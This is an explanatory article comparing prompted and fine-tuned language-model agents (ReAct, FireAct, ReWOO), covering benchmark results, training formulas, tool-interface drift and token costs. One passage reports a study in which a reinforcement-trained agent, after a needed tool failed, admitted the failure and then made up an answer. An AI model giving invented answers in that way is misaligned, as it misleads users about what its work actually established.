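# Few-shot and fine-tuned LLM agents compared: error accumulation, context limits and inference cost

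## How tool-using agents are prompted and trained

A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads each result before its next step. The tools might be a search engine, a code interpreter, a terminal or a company's booking system. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the text the model reads, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. A run can take five steps or several hundred, and its full record is called a trajectory.

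People can try to improve an agent's performance on a kind of task by changing the prompt or by training the model further. Changes to the prompt include clearer instructions, better tool descriptions and sometimes a few worked examples, which the literature calls exemplars. Further training changes the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets), using either recorded trajectories or the outcomes of the model's own attempts. The choice affects how errors accumulate over a long run, what the run costs, and how much of the context window it uses. The context window is the most text a model can read at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

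### One run, step by step

The usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, who had a language model write a short thought before each action. For factual questions, they gave it three tools. One searches for a Wikipedia page and returns its first five sentences, one finds the next sentence on that page that contains a given phrase, and one submits the answer. The table shows a run that the researchers wrote by hand, with the thoughts paraphrased. The agent has to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into.

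| Model call | What the model reads | Thought it writes | Tool call it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, any exemplars, the question | Find the area first, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" |
| 2 | All of the above, plus the opening of the Wikipedia page | The opening leaves out the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" |
| 3 | All of the above, plus a sentence naming the High Plains | Now find how high the High Plains are | Search "High Plains" |
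| 4 | All of the above, plus a notice that the name covers two regions | The American one is the right one | Search "High Plains (United States)" |
| 5 | All of the above, plus a passage giving 1,800 to 7,000 ft | That answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" |

A thought changes nothing outside the transcript and returns no result. Its only effect is that it becomes part of the input to later calls. Tool results guide the agent's next steps. When the search in call 3 hits an ambiguous name, call 4 can correct the search because the notice about the ambiguity is now part of the input.

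The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness normally resends the whole transcript each time. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) write the input at step $t$ as $s_t = (p, q, \mathcal{T}_{t-1})$, where $p$ is the system prompt, $q$ the user's request and $\mathcal{T}_{t-1}$ the history of all earlier calls and results. Each request in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, likewise contains the instructions, the tool definitions and all earlier reasoning, calls and outputs, so the previous prompt is an exact prefix of the new one (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The total text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, although the provider can reuse its computation for the unchanged prefix. One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, and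 Codex then replaces the transcript with a shorter substitute.

How long the loop runs depends on the task, and five benchmarks come up again and again:

- HotpotQA, the source of the Colorado question, asks for answers that combine facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.
- ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as putting a plate on the coffee table; some games take an expert more than 50 steps.
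- AppWorld sets everyday digital chores that the agent completes by writing code against the programming interfaces of simulated apps.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from GitHub, the code-hosting site, that the agent must resolve in the existing codebase.
- Terminal-Bench sets long tasks in a command-line terminal. Version 2.0 has 89 of them, and version 2.1 repairs 28 of those, which is why *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares scores only within a version.

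### Prompting, imitation and reward

In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) divide methods for getting a model to use tools well into prompting, supervised learning and reward-driven learning.

Few-shot prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. A person writes exemplars, checks the resulting runs and revises the text. For HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues picked six training questions at random, wrote a full trajectory for each and found that adding more did not help. For ALFWorld, they annotated three trajectories per task type and put two in each prompt. The method needs very little data, but every model call must include the exemplars, and Hu and colleagues count latency, token cost and brittleness on long tasks as its main weaknesses. Tasks with many possible actions also need more demonstrations than a short context window can hold,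 a limit Yao and colleagues ran into in 2022.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what a recorded agent wrote. *CaPtain* (2026), a project on agents that control robots, gives the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} w_t \, \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the transcript up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's thought and tool call at that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to $a_t$ after reading $h_t$. The penalty $\ell_t$ shrinks as that probability rises. The weight $w_t$ is zero for steps where the recorded agent was stuck in repeated failures. The model reads tool results as part of $h_t$, but the loss does not include predicting them. The formula also has no term for whether the task succeeded, so success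 affects training only through the choice of recordings. For example, *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and search, selects 15,748 trajectories that passed a verifier from one set of 22,309.

Outside the language-model field, this method is called imitation learning or behaviour cloning. The recordings can come from people, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) notes, or from a stronger model. Training a cheaper student model on a stronger teacher's output in this way is called distillation. In *CaPtain* the student is Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that scored 0% in the robot harness with prompting alone. *CaPtain* then trains it on about 26,000 examples (some 860 million tokens), mainly from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. General-purpose recipes use more examples. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) uses up to 100,000 trajectories, and *Priming Base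 Models for Agentic Post-Training* uses about 430,000, most of them from the Chinese model GLM-5.2. One known weakness is that the student learns from situations the teacher encountered, and its own mistakes may lead it into different ones.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no recordings. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training makes whatever earned reward more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward $\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ over the trajectories $\tau$ that the model itself produces. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

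$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), another robot project, each training round draws 16 task instances and has the model play each one 8 times. Suppose that two of the eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then pushes up the probability of the tokens in the successful runs and pushes down the others.

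If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO can therefore do little for a model that starts at 0%, which is a good reason for *CaPtain* to begin with SFT. The robot project that plays each task eight times starts from the same Qwen3.5-4B but skips demonstrations, which can only work if the model earns some reward from the start. Long runs are also difficult because, as Kim and colleagues point out, GRPO gives every step of a run the same score. If a run fails at the end, training discourages a sensible first step along with the step that caused the failure. A variant called GiGPO adds a comparison between individual steps.

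RL requires tasks, an environment that the trainer can reset, and a reliable checker. In October 2025, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* reported that most real-world environments lacked reliable simulators, standard ways to reset and scalable evaluation platforms, which made large-scale RL for agents expensive and brittle. The supply of environments has grown quickly since. By mid-2026, Li, Jin and colleagues could survey methods for building them, including automatic generation, in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). Builders also combine SFT with RL. *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and then RL beat the strongest earlier models of that size.

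### When a tool changes

Developers often rename tool parameters, merge functions and add new ones. Editing the tool descriptions updates a prompted agent on its next run, but stored records of calls that once worked can become invalid. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem schema drift and reports that few systems check for it. Changing tools in the middle of a run also adds computation. Tool definitions sit near the start of the prompt, so a new list invalidates the cached prefix and the provider has to process the long transcript again.

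Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested how changes to tool interfaces affect a frozen Qwen3.5-9B. They renamed parameters, left examples with outdated field names in the descriptions and added distractor tools. Out of 200 single-turn function-calling problems, the model failed 45 that it had solved before. A checker then compared each call with the current definitions, listed the specific errors and gave the model one attempt to repair them. This recovered 33 of the 45 without any training, using about 47% more tokens. Simply asking again barely helped. In a separate breakdown on dialogue problems, most of the harm came from the distractor tools, and less from outdated examples or new parameter names. These problems are short, though, and a wrong call in the middle of a long run may do more harm than one in isolation.

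A fine-tuned agent's habits are stored in its weights, so they can persist when its tools change. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on place lookups and calculations in a sandbox, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and then altering the tools. One test kept a familiar tool name but rewrote the description to forbid its use. This lowered the model's accuracy by 29.8 points before the training and by 50.4 points after 800 steps of SFT. In another test, the tool's reply told the agent to use a different tool, which lowered accuracy by 8.5 points before the training and by 45.3 points after SFT. The SFT model often treated the redirection as a success message and carried on, while the GRPO model followed it. Both trained models failed when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools depended on each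 other. When a needed tool failed permanently, the GRPO model typically acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer.

The model is small and old and the tasks are narrow, so the drops may not be as large in agents trained on hundreds of thousands of varied trajectories. When Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the training set with trajectories containing renamed tools, odd replies and dead ends, the two shortfalls shrank to 4.1 and 5.3 points, which also suggests that the fault lies largely in the data.

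Kim and colleagues found something similar in ALFWorld, which they recast as 13 tools and then, after training, merged into 5. Agents trained in a bare harness did well on the original tools but far worse on the merged ones. Agents trained with richer tool descriptions and a list of the currently valid tools at each step adapted much better. Adding that help only after training worked less well. The list comes from the game's simulator, however, and a real deployment will often have no equivalent. If the help is missing and the agent keeps its old habits, its owner has to gather new trajectories or rebuild the environment, then train again.

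### What "open-loop" means

The term "open-loop" comes from control engineering, where it describes a controller that acts without measuring the effects of its actions. Li and colleagues apply it to both acting and training. An agent acts open-loop when it plans the full sequence of tool calls from the request and carries it out regardless of what the calls return. Training is open-loop when the loss compares the model's text with a fixed reference, so the model is never trained on the results of its own output.

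Confusing the two senses of "open-loop", acting without reacting to results and training without learning from outcomes, leads people to call prompted agents open-loop when they are not. A ReAct-style agent reacts to every result, so Yao and colleagues rightly describe theirs as a closed-loop system. It does not learn from outcomes, though, because its weights stay the same however many runs fail. An agent that has gone through SFT had open-loop training in Li and colleagues' second sense, yet it too reads results as it works and should react to them, although the model that mistook a redirection for a success failed to do so. The term is clearest when it describes plans, where it means that every tool call is fixed before any result comes in. Some designers choose such plans to save tokens.

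### Why the contrast has blurred

In 2022, prompting and training were easy to tell apart. *ReAct* used a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, which got its knowledge of the Wikipedia tools from the prompt. But even then, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions did better with the same prompts, and Yao and colleagues suspected that the tuning was the reason.

Developers now train models to use tools before users prompt them. The training data for *ZGCM-1* include trajectories of web research, software engineering and terminal work, and the 430,000 trajectories in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* also cover conversational tool use and office tasks. Prompts are also tailored to models, and Codex ships with instruction files for particular ones. The prompt that Bolin describes consists of instructions, tool definitions, permissions, details of the user's machine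 and the request, with no separate section for example trajectories. A "prompted agent" in 2026 is usually a heavily trained model whose weights the user leaves unchanged.

Comparing a prompted agent with a fine-tuned one therefore means comparing the maker's training alone with that training plus one more round, often on a much smaller model. The practical question is whether to train further, or to train a small model to replace a large one. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* tries both prompting and training. It first runs GPT-6 Astra through an API to control simulated robots, then tests whether a model with 4 billion parameters can learn to use the same interface. The small model may be useless without further training, as the 0% score in *CaPtain* shows. That training costs money up front and may have to be repeated whenever the tools change, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on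 how many runs the agent will make.

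## Question answering with a search tool: ReAct and FireAct

The first direct comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned agents used HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions. Researchers usually score it by exact match, the percentage of questions on which the agent's answer matches the reference answer word for word. This measure is strict. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of their ReAct agent's failures, they found that 29% were correct answers that did not quite match the reference. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and current ones are far stronger, so the scores are out of date. The gaps between methods are more useful because many of their causes still apply.

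### ReAct on large and small models

Yao and colleagues compared four ways of prompting the same model. They started from the ReAct prompt with its six exemplars and deleted parts of it to make the other three. Without the tool calls it became a chain-of-thought prompt, in which the model reasons in writing and answers from memory. Without the thoughts it became an "Act-only" prompt, and without either it was a plain list of questions and answers. PaLM-540B scored as follows:

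| Prompting method | Searches Wikipedia? | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | 28.7 |
| Chain of thought | No | 29.4 |
| Act-only | Yes | 25.7 |
| ReAct | Yes | 27.4 |
| ReAct, with a chain-of-thought vote if it does not finish | Yes | 35.1 |

Searching alone did not help. The best method ran ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, sampled up to 21 chain-of-thought answers and took the most common one. It still scored far below the best specialised system, which reached 67.5 after training on about 140,000 examples.

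To find out why, the researchers labelled 200 runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from chain of thought. Made-up facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. In 47% of ReAct's failures the reasoning went wrong, and one frequent pattern was a loop in which the model kept writing the same thought and action. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to think of a better query. These are early examples of error accumulation, since a bad step stays in the transcript for the rest of the run. Allowing more steps did not improve the score.

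On the smaller PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B models, ReAct prompting came last of the four methods, which Yao and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few exemplars. They then fine-tuned both models on 3,000 trajectories in which the prompted 540B model had answered training questions correctly. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods. With it, the fine-tuned 8B model beat all four prompting methods on the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat all four on the 540B model.

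The student could beat its teacher because it was trained only on the teacher's successful trajectories. PaLM-540B answered 27.4% of the test questions correctly with ReAct. At that rate, it would have needed about 11,000 attempts to produce 3,000 successes, and the filter would have removed about 8,000 failures. The student also learned from 3,000 trajectories, while the teacher's prompt contained six.

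Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the same small models to answer directly or with chain of thought, as a control for the possibility that fine-tuning merely taught them what HotpotQA answers look like. These models did much worse than the ones trained to search, and they began to degrade after one or two thousand training steps, when the search models were still improving. The researchers' explanation is that training a model to answer from memory makes it memorise particular facts, some of them false, while training it to search teaches a skill that also works on new questions.

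Two other benchmarks in the same paper seem to favour prompting. In the household game ALFWorld, PaLM-540B with two exemplars won 71% of games, against 37% for BUTLER, an agent trained by imitation on 100,000 expert trajectories per task type. In WebShop, a simulated online store, prompting with one exemplar gave a success rate of 40.0%, against 29.1% for an agent trained on 1,012 human trajectories. But these comparisons change the model as well as the method, since the trained agents did not use a 540-billion-parameter language model. The 71% is also the result for the best of six prompts, which averaged 57% and went as low as 48%. Yao and colleagues also mention that an earlier team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 3,553 games and did much better than BUTLER. They left that result out of the table because the model had trained on all the task types together. The HotpotQA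 experiment is the fairer test of prompting against fine-tuning, since every model in it belongs to the PaLM family.

### FireAct: 500 trajectories from GPT-4

Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, set out to check whether the HotpotQA result held for other models. The team included Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author. They replaced the Wikipedia tool with a Google search that returns one short snippet, and proceeded as follows:

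1. GPT-4, with a few exemplars in its prompt, attempted questions from HotpotQA's training set. The researchers kept 500 ReAct trajectories that ended in the right answer.
2. For some experiments they added trajectories from two other prompting methods and converted everything to the ReAct format. A chain-of-thought answer became a run with a single round, in which the reasoning is the thought and the only action is to submit the answer. The other method, Reflexion, already looks like ReAct, except that the model also has to reflect on its progress, here at the sixth and tenth rounds.
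3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, and several open models with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
4. The fine-tuned models answered 500 new HotpotQA questions with no exemplars in the prompt.

With only the 500 ReAct trajectories as training data, every model improved:

| Model | Prompted with ReAct (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
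|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.4 | 27.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 20.8 | 29.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gains are probably real, including the 7.8 points for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B also beat every way of prompting GPT-3.5. This time no student outscored the teacher, GPT-4, which scored 42.0 when prompted with ReAct and 45.0 with chain of thought. But GPT-4 with ReAct scored only 2.8 points higher than fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is about one standard error, so 500 questions are too few to tell which of the two is better.

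Stronger base models needed less fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 reached a score of about 35 with 100 trajectories and gained little after 200. The Llama models could not learn the format from 200 trajectories and began to give reasonable answers at 500. With 1,000, Llama-2-13B matched GPT-3.5 trained on 100. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-2-7B gave a score of 30.2, four points higher than LoRA, but it required four data-centre GPUs, while LoRA ran on one consumer card.

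Mixing prompting methods in the training data helped little. Adding 187 chain-of-thought trajectories raised GPT-3.5's score from 39.4 to 41.0, which is within the noise, and shortened its runs from 3.2 rounds to 2.7. Adding 47 Reflexion trajectories lengthened them to 3.8 rounds without raising the score, and the smaller CodeLlama models did worse with the full mix than with ReAct alone. An oracle that picked the best method for each question would have scored 52.0, so a model that chose well between searching and answering from memory could have done much better.

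### What dropping the exemplars saved

Fine-tuning also made the agent faster and slightly cheaper. Prompted GPT-3.5 took 9.0 seconds and cost $0.0026 per question, while the fine-tuned version took 2.7 seconds and cost $0.0022. OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for the fine-tuned model, yet each question cost less, so the model must have used roughly a tenth of the tokens. It used fewer because it does not need the exemplars, which the prompted agent sends again with each of its three or four model calls.

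Fine-tuning saved little money. Chen and colleagues paid about $10 for each fine-tuning run of GPT-3.5 and saved $0.0004 per question, so recovering the cost of a run takes 25,000 questions, not counting the cost of generating the trajectories with GPT-4. Speed and accuracy were stronger reasons to fine-tune. The cost argument would probably be weaker today, because exemplars are easy to cache and many current prompts have none.

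### When half the searches fail

Chen and colleagues then deliberately made the search tool unreliable. In one test, each search had a 50% chance of returning only the word "None". In another, each search had a 50% chance of returning a random result from an earlier search.

| GPT-3.5 agent | Working search (%) | Half return "None" (%) | Half return a random result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with ReAct | 31.4 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
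| Fine-tuned | 39.2 | 33.6 | 37.2 |

When half the searches came back empty, the prompted agent lost about a third of its score and the fine-tuned agent lost about a seventh. GPT-3.5 scored 28.0 with chain of thought and no tools, which was better than the prompted agent did with an unreliable search engine. The fine-tuned agent scored above 28.0 in both tests.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the training data explain the difference. Some of the 500 GPT-4 trajectories contain useless searches, followed by GPT-4's steps to recover, and the few exemplars that fit in a prompt can show far fewer such cases. If they are right, the model learned to handle the kinds of failure in its training data rather than becoming robust in general. The fine-tuned model may also have relied more on its memory, and the scores alone cannot rule that out.

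Later work supports the narrower reading. The SFT agents that Lv and colleagues tested coped much better with altered tools once their training data included such alterations. The tests also covered failures like FireAct's, in which a tool returned an error message or silently returned an empty value, and the agent had to notice and switch to a second tool that could do the same job.

### Transfer to other questions

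Bamboogle is a set of 125 questions much like HotpotQA's, except that a single Google search cannot answer them. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 44.0 on it, against 40.8 for prompted GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning generalises better, but the difference is only four questions (55 correct against 51), which could easily be chance. The Llama-2-7B results are stronger evidence. With ReAct exemplars in the prompt, the model scored 11.2 on Bamboogle before fine-tuning on HotpotQA and 35.2 after.

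The skill did not carry over to different types of question. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, fine-tuning on HotpotQA lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 59.0 to 52.0, about chance level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the score barely moved, from 33.2 to 34.0. When prompted for a direct answer or chain of thought instead of ReAct, the fine-tuned model got none of the Bamboogle questions right and about 5% of the MMLU ones. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was presumably not answering in the required form. Chen and colleagues do not give the same figures for the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not explain all of these failures.

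FireAct addressed this by adding training data from StrategyQA and MMLU. GPT-3.5 still scored 39.2 on HotpotQA, which suggests that one model can learn several tasks without forgetting the first. But it scored only 55.5 on StrategyQA, below the 61.0 achieved with prompting. Adding chain-of-thought trajectories, in which the model answers without searching, raised the StrategyQA score to 72.9. On MMLU, even the best fine-tuned agent (65.8) scored lower than GPT-3.5 with a plain question-and-answer prompt (68.6), probably because searching was a distraction on many of these questions.

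All of these tests kept the same search tool, with the same name and call format, so they could not show whether a fine-tuned agent depends on the tool's name or call format. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed only the action names in 16 environments, replacing each with a synonym or a meaningless symbol. The tasks stayed the same, and the prompt described every action in detail. On ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names but lowered it from an average of 47 to 40 with the new ones. On WebShop, the new names reduced the score of AgentLM-14B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, from 61.2 to below 5, while prompted GPT-3.5 did slightly better with them. Fine-tuned models often still outperformed their untrained versions despite the drop, so some of what they had learned did not depend on the names. Still,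 a score on the training interface can overstate how much a fine-tuned agent understands about its tools.

### Whether the tools helped at all

In both comparisons, chain of thought without the search tool beat ReAct on HotpotQA, first with PaLM-540B and a year later with GPT-4. Prompted ReAct is therefore a weak baseline on this benchmark, and beating it by fine-tuning is less impressive than it sounds.

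*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a larger scale, with 342 experiments. It used four models (GPT-3, Flan-UL2-20B and two sizes of Flan-PaLM) on two sets of knowledge questions and two of arithmetic problems. The tools were Google search and a calculator. Some of the five strategies called a tool while the model was writing its answer, and others used the tool to check and correct a finished draft or step. The researchers wrote 184 new demonstrations because the popular ones appear so often online that the models had probably seen them in training. To make the comparison fair, they also tested the models without tools, using a normal chain-of-thought prompt and versions of the tool prompts in which the model made up the tool's output itself.

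In 10 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset, the best method used no tool. Where tools did win, the margin was sometimes tiny. On the GSM8K maths problems, GPT-3 averaged 58.7% with its best calculator strategy and 58.4% with chain of thought. The gain was larger on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step knowledge questions, where search raised GPT-3's score by about five points. Tools also did not help more on hard questions, such as those about obscure people and places or with very large numbers, where one would most expect them to help.

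Tool use also multiplied the number of prompt tokens by 5 to 10 and generated tokens by 2 to 5, partly because the model processes its prompt again after every call. On the knowledge questions, GPT-3 used about 350 prompt tokens per question without tools and roughly 1,800 to 3,800 with them. There was no general link between how many tokens a strategy used and how well it did.

The models called a tool in more than 70% of cases under every strategy, but they called the tools badly. Jacovi and colleagues looked at 50 wrong answers and found that with the search engine, about 60% came from a bad query, 10% from a bad search result and 30% from a wrong conclusion. With the calculator, about 80% came from a wrong input. This helps to explain why fine-tuning worked in FireAct, because 500 good trajectories can teach a model how to write search queries.

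The researchers blamed earlier, more optimistic findings on five common mistakes in evaluation:

1. Changing the strategy and the tool at the same time, so that nobody can tell which one made the difference.
2. Forcing the no-tool baseline into the format of the tool-using method, when the best way to solve a problem without tools may look quite different.
3. Testing only one model, although the best strategy varies a lot from model to model.
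4. Using one prompt with one set of demonstrations, although scores can swing widely with the choice.
5. Ignoring the cost in tokens.

ReAct and FireAct avoid some of these problems. Both tried several models, and FireAct reported time and cost. But they used different search tools, so the ReAct scores of 27.4 for PaLM-540B and 31.4 for GPT-3.5 are not directly comparable. FireAct also lacks ReAct's control, a student model fine-tuned to answer without searching, so it is hard to say how much of the jump from 31.4 to 39.2 comes from better searching and how much from learning to phrase answers the way HotpotQA expects.

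Jacovi and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark questions may have leaked into the models' training data, which would make tools look less necessary. They also noted that each task needed only one kind of tool and that they ran each combination once. In the Google blog post *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, Jacovi (2024) restricted the conclusion to models not explicitly trained to use tools. He wrote that such training looked more promising and named Gemini, GPT-4 and Command-R as models that had already had it.

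### What training on tools has changed

Developers now routinely train models to use tools, and much of the models' work, such as running a test suite or booking a flight, can't be done without tools. On tasks that can be done either way, tools help more than they did in 2023, but they still don't always help.

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tested six frontier models on questions built on altered patient records. With a tool that fetched one section of the record at a time, five of the six scored between 2.5 and 20.3 points higher than they did single-shot. GPT-5.4's score did not change. The best agent scored only 27%.

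Chip design showed the opposite result. In *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), most frontier models wrote worse code in Verilog, a hardware description language, when they had to find and edit the files with Linux commands than when they answered a prompt directly. The comparison puts tools at some disadvantage, because the agents had extra work to do and could not submit their answer as plain text. But scores tended to fall even when the models ran inside the agent program without tools, so the program itself probably caused part of the drop.

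Even when a model has been trained to use tools, its success may not depend on them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examines agents that work with both images and text. It reports that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with its tools were also solvable in at least one setting without them, as were 96.0% of those Thyme solved. Many of the tool calls only confirmed information the model already had. Researchers also still make some of the mistakes on Jacovi's list. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, criticises earlier work for drawing its tools from a single source and testing them on a few models from one family. It also finds that tools have hidden drawbacks.

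## Planning every tool call in advance: ReWOO

FireAct's fine-tuned models used fewer tokens because they no longer needed exemplars. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) saved tokens without training by changing when the agent calls the model. A ReAct-style agent calls it after every tool result. ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", calls it once to plan all the tool calls and once to write the answer. Hu and colleagues class this as a prompting method with "decoupled planning and execution".

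### A two-hop question

ReWOO has three parts. The planner is a model call that reads the question, the tool descriptions and some examples, then writes the full list of tool calls. The worker runs those calls and stores the results. The solver is a second model call that uses the plan and the results to answer the question.

A two-hop question is awkward for this design because the second lookup needs a fact from the first. The planner handles it with labels. Each call stores its result under a label (#E1, #E2 and so on, with E for evidence), and a later call can use the label in place of text that does not exist yet. One of Xu and colleagues' examples comes from HotpotQA and asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Raymond Polito. The planner wrote these four calls before any search had run:

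| Label | Tool | Input in the plan (paraphrased) | Result when the worker runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| #E1 | Wikipedia | Jon Raymond Polito | A biography that mentions several films, including *The Rocketeer* |
| #E2 | Language model | Name the 1989 comic book, given #E1 | *The Rocketeer* |
| #E3 | Wikipedia | The film version of #E2 | An article that credits the character to Dave Stevens |
| #E4 | Language model | Who made #E2, given #E3? | Dave Stevens |

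The planner wrote the third call without knowing the comic's name, and the worker filled in "The Rocketeer" before searching. The solver then answered correctly. Two of the tools are language models, so ReWOO made four model calls, while a ReAct agent solved the same question in three. ReWOO's calls are shorter, though, because only the planner reads the exemplars and only the solver reads all the results.

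### How the input grows

Suppose that the fixed part of the prompt (instructions, tool descriptions, exemplars and question) has $P$ tokens and that each step adds $r$ tokens of thought, tool call and result. In an ordinary loop, call number $j$ reads the fixed part plus everything from the $j-1$ earlier steps. Over $k$ steps the model therefore reads

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(P+(j-1)\,r\bigr)=kP+r\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

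tokens. The first term is the cost of resending the prompt and grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second is the cost of resending the transcript and grows with its square.

In ReWOO the planner reads the fixed part once. The solver reads the question and some instructions again, plus one plan and one result per step, so the total grows only linearly with $k$. The table compares the two for $P = 2{,}000$, of which 1,600 tokens are exemplars, and $r = 300$. The ReWOO figures include an assumed 400 tokens for the solver's question and instructions, and exclude whatever the language-model tools read.

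| Steps | Ordinary loop | Ordinary loop without exemplars | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 3,900 |
| 50 | 467,500 | 387,500 | 17,400 |

The exemplars make up 62% of the loop's input at five steps but only 17% at fifty. Training a model to work without them, as FireAct did, therefore saves the largest share of input on short tasks. On long tasks nearly all the input is transcript, so only a method that stops resending it makes much difference. The cost gap is smaller than the table suggests, because providers now bill repeated text at a fraction of the normal price (prompt caching). Also, few tasks would let a planner list fifty correct calls in advance.

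### Results on GPT-3.5

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public benchmarks, giving both the same tools and the same example questions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was right. The "no tools" column shows the better result from two prompts, a direct question and chain of thought.

| Benchmark | No tools (%) | ReAct (%) | ReWOO (%) | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
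| HotpotQA | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA | 80.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| Physics questions | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| Sports questions | 68.0 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |

Summed over the six benchmarks, ReWOO's average token counts were 64% lower than ReAct's. HotpotQA accounts for nearly half of ReAct's total, and the average saving is 51% when each benchmark counts equally. HotpotQA was the only benchmark with six exemplars, which ReAct resent at each of about five steps. ReAct's exemplars also included the text of Wikipedia results, while ReWOO's contained only plans. The saving was smallest on StrategyQA (24%), where ReAct had one exemplar and took fewer than three steps.

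The gain in accuracy is less certain. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 points, but their scores average 58.3 for ReAct and 60.9 for ReWOO, a gain of 2.6 points. The 4.4 is probably a relative figure, since 2.6 is about 4.5% of 58.3. The gap on HotpotQA could easily be chance, and ReAct scored higher there under exact match, 32.2 to 30.4. Only the 7.2-point gain on TriviaQA is clearly more than noise. Still, it is surprising that planning every call before seeing any results did not make the agent less accurate on average.

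A model with no tools beat both ReWOO and ReAct on TriviaQA, GSM8K and the sports questions. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote questions about the 2023 State of the Union address that the model could not answer from memory. On these questions, ReWOO scored 70.2, ReAct 64.8 and the best prompt without tools 60.8.

### When every tool fails

To find out why ReAct did no better, the researchers read 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each method. ReAct's reasoning went wrong in 76 of its runs, against 51 for ReWOO. The agent also often looped, trying one tool, switching to a second when the first failed, and then going back to the first. ReAct hit GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens in 18 runs and ReWOO in none. ReWOO had more runs with unhelpful tool results (29 against 20) and more in which the solver drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence (11 against 3).

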